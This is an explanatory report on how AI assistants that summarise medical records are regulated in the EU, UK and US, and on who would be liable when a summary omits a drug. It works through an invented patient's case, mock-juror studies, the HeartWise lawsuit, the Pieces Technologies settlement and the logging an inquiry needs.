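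- **Accuracy:** the system must perform at an appropriate level throughout its life, and the maker must declare the accuracy measures in the instructions.

The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for summaries or require a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An assistant could therefore have a well-designed override button that clinicians rarely press when they should.

These duties don't apply yet, although device law does. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For uses the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, they begin on 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a vendor that replaces the underlying model will need to check whether that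 is a significant change.

| Output | Is it a device in the EU? | Probable class | High-risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | Uncertain. More likely if the maker promotes it for treatment decisions | IIa or higher, if it is a device for such decisions | From August 2028, if a notified body must assess it |
| Ranked list of diagnoses | Yes | IIa or higher | From August 2028 |
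| Urgent deterioration warning | Yes | IIb or III | From August 2028, or December 2027 if it triages emergency patients |

The AI Act's duties for medical devices could still change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly. A vendor planning for 2028 should check the proposal's status.

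Device law exempts hospitals that build their own assistants from many requirements if they use the software only within their own institution and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They must still meet the general safety requirements and have a suitable quality system. Saint-Luc hospital in Brussels, which runs its own assistant, would need that justification for any function that counts as a device. The justification will become harder to give as record vendors add similar features.

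### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Great Britain's rules derive from older EU law. They put much software in class I, the lowest-risk class, where makers register the product and declare for themselves that it complies. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England says that software that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, but that software that uses generative AI to summarise likely is. The guidance covers notes made from conversations, but a vendor that uses the same technology to summarise medical records would struggle to explain why its product should be treated differently.

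England's health service also has two clinical safety standards that apply even when software isn't a medical device. DCB0129 covers the maker, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the software into use. Both the maker and the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case before launch. Mrs Adler's hospital might log "summary leaves out a drug allergy" as a hazard, with evidence that the safeguards against it work. The standards come closer than the US exemption to requiring proof that human review is effective, but they let the hospital decide how much proof is enough.

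### The dispute over light regulation

Supporters of lighter rules argue that Congress has already settled the matter. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the FDA's earlier guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts critics' argument that the earlier guidance's extra conditions held back new tools. Under that guidance, a vendor might add two unsuitable treatments to a list to avoid device status, which would give a doctor more to read without making the advice safer.

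Freedom to change a product can also help patients. A vendor that finds its assistant expanding an abbreviation wrongly can correct an exempt product the same week, but a change to a device may need another submission to the regulator. The FDA can authorise some planned changes in advance, but only if the developer foresees them. During any delay, patients may miss out on benefits such as the better treatment plans that physicians wrote with GPT-5.4's help.

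Opponents reply that the exemption relies on review by clinicians, which often fails. The statute requires that the software be meant to let a clinician review the basis for a recommendation, but not that clinicians carry out that review or that it reveal mistakes. In the children's emergency department trial, clinicians could compare the drafts with the record but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in place.

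FDA guidance treats automation bias mainly as a reason to regulate tools used for urgent decisions, because people rely on software more when they have little time. Doctors can be just as rushed when they read routine summaries, even though the decisions involved aren't urgent in the FDA's sense.

The evidence on missed errors supports the opponents' view of human review, but it doesn't show that treating every assistant as a device would solve the problem. Device status doesn't guarantee continued monitoring. Dolin and colleagues point out that few of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a monitoring plan.

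A narrower rule could address the disputed assumption by requiring vendors that claim the exemption to publish a test in which clinicians use the product's links and explanations to look for planted errors and omissions. The FDA already says developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A test with a few dozen clinicians would take far less time than a full device review, and vendors could repeat it when a new model substantially changed the output.

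## Who is responsible when an output is wrong

Ruth Adler, the invented heart-failure patient, arrives at hospital with fluid around her right lung. In May a cardiologist elsewhere started her on apixaban, a blood thinner, and only his letter mentions it. The assistant's summary leaves apixaban off her list of medicines. She is too breathless to answer many questions, so the doctor on duty relies on the summary and drains the fluid with a needle. She bleeds into her chest and needs emergency surgery. She survives, and sues the doctor, the hospital and the vendor.

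As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a judgment on an error by an AI assistant that reads medical records. Lawyers in such a case would have to argue from general malpractice law and from cases about other technology.

### What Mrs Adler would have to prove

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that a malpractice claim in both the United States and Germany requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and an injury that the breach caused. A claimant would need different facts against each defendant.

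| Defendant | What she would try to show | What the defendant would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A careful doctor would have looked for blood thinners before using a needle, and would then have waited | The hospital supplied the summary for this purpose, and she was too ill to wait |
| Hospital | It is liable for its doctor's mistake, or it was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the assistant | It told staff to verify every summary |
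| Vendor | The product was defective, and a sound one would have listed apixaban | Its terms tell clinicians to check the record, and the hospital controlled which documents the assistant could read |

All three claims could fail on causation. If she was so ill that any doctor would have drained the fluid at once, the omission made no difference.

If the plaintiff wins, a court may divide the damages. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns half the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the vendor. If the hospital's contract contains an indemnification clause, a promise to cover the vendor's losses, the hospital could pay $500,000 instead of $300,000. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's October framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management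 for Using AI Tools* advises hospitals to bargain for indemnification in their own favour, adequate insurance held by the developer, help with monitoring, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use don't apply.

### The doctor and the standard of care

The legal standard for a doctor is what a competent physician would do in the same circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. In the United States, a lay jury usually hears experts hired by each side and then decides whether the doctor met this standard. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

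Doctors routinely check for blood thinners before a procedure that can cause bleeding, and the letter was in Mrs Adler's file, so her doctor is open to blame for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the San Diego test of Epic's summaries, concludes that the physician must verify a summary and would be liable for acting on wrong information. The doctor could answer that nothing in the summary was false and that an omission is hard to notice.

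US medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, take a similar position. Under guidance their national federation adopted in 2024, doctors are responsible for how they use AI and should be able to explain a decision, whether or not they followed the tool. A board can restrict a doctor's licence, but it doesn't compensate the patient.

A doctor who refuses to use an assistant can also be at fault. Suppose the summary had listed Mrs Adler's apixaban, but her doctor had ignored the summary, skimmed the notes and missed the drug. Her lawyers would argue that a careful doctor would have spent a few seconds reading the summary. This argument is stronger when the hospital has already put the summary on the screen than when the doctor would have had to buy the software.

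Whether a physician is liable for not using an AI assistant depends partly on common practice. In early 2026 most US physicians still didn't use AI chart summaries. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says that the standard of care may come to include AI. Courts can also require more than a profession's usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a younger patient a simple glaucoma test, although their specialty didn't routinely test people her age. Such rulings are rare, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a cheap and demonstrably accurate assistant.

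### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Because there are few court rulings, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In a study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that participants sided with the patient in 72.9% of the brain cases and 78.7% of the cancer cases when an AI system had flagged the problem. They did so less often when the AI had also missed it.

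Mrs Adler's case resembles the second situation, because the doctor and the assistant both missed the apixaban. The result suggests that jurors would be more lenient with her doctor than with one who had ignored a correct warning. But a radiologist forms an opinion from the scan, while her doctor used the summary instead of the record.

Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when told how often the AI was wrong. Such information helps a doctor who has overridden a tool, since false alarms are a reason to disagree with it. But it could hurt Mrs Adler's doctor, because if the assistant is known to omit medicines, Mrs Adler's lawyers can say that relying on it was careless.

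Bernstein's team also varied how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 participants, who again read about a missed brain bleed. According to Bettelheim, double-checking the AI's results reduced the blame, but doctors may not have time for it.

Tacconelli and colleagues tested treatment advice. Their participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

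| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.) All three groups rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it. They rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about the same. The US results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which reported the original experiment with 2,000 US adults.

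In both the second and third rows, the patient gets a nonstandard dose, but US adults and German physicians judged the doctor more kindly when the AI had recommended it. The effect was under one point in both groups, and German adults showed no clear difference.

All the participants read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial, and none of the experiments involved a summary that omitted something. The results indicate jurors' instincts but do not predict verdicts.

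### The hospital's own duties

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so if the hospital employs the doctor, Mrs Adler may not need to prove that the hospital itself was at fault. But many US hospital doctors are independent contractors. In that case, she might have to show that the hospital breached a duty of its own, and many states recognise such duties.

She would start with selection, asking whether anyone tested the assistant on patients whose medicines appear only in outside letters. A hospital that bought the product after a demonstration on tidy records would struggle to answer.

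Her lawyers would also ask about training. An instruction to "verify the output" is weak evidence if nobody told staff that summaries tend to leave things out, or if the rota left them no time to check. *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a toolkit that recommends training requirements and clear accountability for AI. Lawyers can use such guidance to show what a careful hospital does, even though it isn't law.

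Monitoring can help either the patient or the hospital in a lawsuit. If three nurses had already reported that the assistant left out medicines prescribed elsewhere, and nobody acted, the reports would show that the hospital knew of the danger. A hospital that never monitored the assistant would have no such reports, but the patient's lawyers could argue that it should have monitored it. The hospital has a better defence if it keeps good records of acting promptly on reported problems.

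### The vendor and product liability

US product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The law is hard to apply to software, which many courts have treated as a service or as information rather than a product, though more recent rulings differ. If a court treats the assistant as a product, Mrs Adler may still have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that always searches outside letters for blood thinners.

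The vendor would blame the doctor. Makers of drugs and medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the physician, and the vendor would argue that its "verify before use" notice met its own duty in the same way. The contract between the vendor and the hospital doesn't bind Mrs Adler, who never signed it, but its terms are evidence of who was supposed to check what. The vendor probably can't use federal approval as a defence. Such approval can block patients' state-law claims over the highest-risk devices, but an assistant exempt from device rules doesn't have it.

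The European Union has settled part of the question. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI and software that users reach over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. If Mrs Adler lived in the EU and the new rules applied:

- She wouldn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, only that the product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury.
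- If she had a plausible claim, a court could order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refused, the court would presume a defect.
- A court could also presume a defect or its causal role if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that it was likely.
- The vendor couldn't use a contract to limit its liability to her. It would also answer for a defect that came from an update under its control.

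A hospital that develops an assistant for its own use could count as a manufacturer too, which matters to hospitals such as Saint-Luc in Brussels. The directive doesn't cover the doctor's own negligence, which national law still governs.

The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product", so a vendor could still argue that a summary is only information. The argument looks weak because the software exists to produce summaries, but no court has ruled on it.

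### Lawsuits and enforcement so far

*Sampson v. HeartWise*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023, is the closest US ruling, though it concerned screening software, not a language model. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic because his father had died of a heart defect. Staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked his heart ultrasound as normal. He died of an inherited heart condition about six weeks after the tests. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

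According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the court rejected the family's negligence claim against HeartWise but revived their fraud claim because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company told the public about its program. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors because nobody had properly presented those claims to the lower court. It did not find any defendant liable.

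A vendor whose contract leaves every decision to clinicians can still be sued over its advertising. Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that HeartWise escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors, but omits the fraud claim against the company. HeartWise told the court that its program was for screening, not diagnosis, while promising in its brochure to end "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

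Mrs Adler couldn't easily bring a similar fraud claim, because patients seldom see the advertising for hospital software. Her hospital did see the advertising and might sue the vendor itself.

The best-known enforcement action also concerns advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a tool that summarised inpatients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, the Texas Attorney General accuses the company of deceptive claims about the tool's accuracy and states that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time.

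If that rate is per summary, supporting it would require reviewing about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. At ten minutes each, the review would take 50,000 hours.

Texas had investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Under the September 2024 settlement, Pieces paid no civil penalty but agreed to disclose its products' known limitations and risks for five years. The company "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that its rate was accurate, according to The HIPAA Journal. It also says the state's press release misrepresents the agreement, as Fierce Healthcare reports in *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the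 rate was accurate.

The advertised rate counted hallucinations but not omissions. A vendor could quote such a rate truthfully even if its assistant had produced Mrs Adler's summary, which contained an omission but no false statement.

Lawsuits over related tools are also scarce. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that no public malpractice case had involved an ambient scribe by September 2026, though a physician and lawyer he interviewed warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Parties often settle malpractice claims privately, and a case can take years to reach judgment. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his treatment for a clot in the lung (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*). That case concerns a consumer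 chatbot with no clinician between it and the patient, so it may have little bearing on hospital tools.

### State laws on review and disclosure

Some states legally require clinicians to check AI output. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record, only if they review all the records the AI creates. They must also tell patients that they use it. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care more generally, and gives them extra time to do so in emergencies.

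Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The law doesn't cover a summary that only the doctor sees.

These rules might not have protected Mrs Adler. A list of medicines may not count as diagnostic use under the first Texas law. Even if it does, the doctor could have reviewed every word of the summary and found nothing wrong, because the fault was in what it left out. Disclosure might have helped more. A patient who is told that software compiled her medicine list may mention the tablets she takes from another hospital, if she is well enough to talk.

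### Three views of who should answer

Medical boards hold that the clinician who signs off on an output is responsible if it is wrong, and vendors' terms of use often assume the same. The boards argue that only the clinician has examined the patient, and that a professional who could blame the software would have less reason to check it. Patients also benefit from having one person who can't shift responsibility to someone else.

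This view fits Mrs Adler's case fairly well. Her doctor could have opened the letter, and fear of a lawsuit might have prompted the doctor to do so. But the doctor couldn't repair the search or lengthen the shift, and clinicians miss many errors even when looking for them. Punishing this doctor would do little to protect the next patient whose summary omits a blood thinner.

Responsibility for an AI tool's errors should fall on those who control the tool and its use. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI used as intended injures a patient. It wants vendors to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use. The association argues that a recommendation can rest on incomplete results or outdated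 diagnoses that a physician cannot verify.

Bettelheim quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins, who argue that people see the human operator as in control of the technology, so the blame "unduly shifts" to that person. Physicians were consistently viewed as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

In Mrs Adler's case, this view focuses on whoever could have got the letter into the summary. Its weakness is the phrase "as intended", because vendors state that clinicians must check the record. A doctor who skipped the letter may therefore not have used the tool as intended and could lose the protection. The proposal would help her doctor only if the law defined intended use by what a working clinician can realistically check. Her hospital's duty also depends on whether it required use of the assistant or only offered it.

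The association represents physicians and would benefit from the change. Hospitals also have interests, and generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Supporters of no-fault schemes argue that an injured patient should be compensated without having to work out which of three organisations' software, settings or staff failed. New Zealand's public accident insurer pays for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence, and patients generally can't sue for compensation for injuries it covers. Sweden's patient insurance pays for injuries that better care could have avoided.

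Mrs Adler would probably do best under this arrangement. Her bleed was avoidable if someone had found the letter and it was safe to wait, and she could be paid sooner and without a trial, though perhaps less than a US jury would award. But nobody would have to find out why the letter was missing. A scheme could investigate each claim and charge vendors and hospitals higher premiums when their systems cause more injuries, but it would still need evidence of what went wrong.

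### The records an inquiry needs

So far nobody knows why apixaban was missing from the summary. The answer could change who is responsible:

| What the stored records show | Where responsibility would tend to fall |
|---|---|
| The hospital had never connected outside letters to the assistant | Hospital |
| The letter was available, but the search didn't return it | Vendor, and the hospital if it never tested for this |
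| The model received the letter but left out the drug | Vendor, and perhaps the developer of the model it rents |
| The doctor had limited the summary to the past month | Doctor, or the vendor if the screen hid the time range |
| The draft listed apixaban, and someone deleted it | The person who made the edit |

To tell these apart, the hospital needs the input, the output and the versions of the model and the search software. A good incident report contains much of this, but the hospital has to store it automatically for every summary, since nobody may notice an error until a patient sues. The input includes the settings the doctor chose and the exact text the model received, because later notes and corrections change the chart. An inquiry also needs two things that an incident report may lack:

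- **The edits**, with the name of the person who made each one and the time.
- **The time spent**, including which source documents the doctor opened and for how long.

Running the assistant again after the injury can't replace these records. The second summary might differ from the first, as Mount Sinai's often did, so a new one that listed apixaban wouldn't show whether the summary the doctor saw had listed it.

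Storing the inputs costs little. At about four characters per token, an input of 120,000 tokens takes up half a megabyte, and a million inputs that size would fit on an ordinary disk. Privacy is the harder problem, because each stored input is another copy of sensitive data that the hospital has to protect. If the vendor holds the logs, the contract should state how long the vendor keeps them and give the hospital access.

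Retention periods can also be too short. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but patients often have two or three years to sue. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence before Mrs Adler's lawyers ask for it.

The viewing times in the log need careful interpretation. If the log shows that the doctor looked at the summary for 15 seconds and never opened the letter, the patient's lawyers will present this as carelessness. If the rota shows that the same doctor was covering two wards that night, the short viewing time is also evidence against the hospital.
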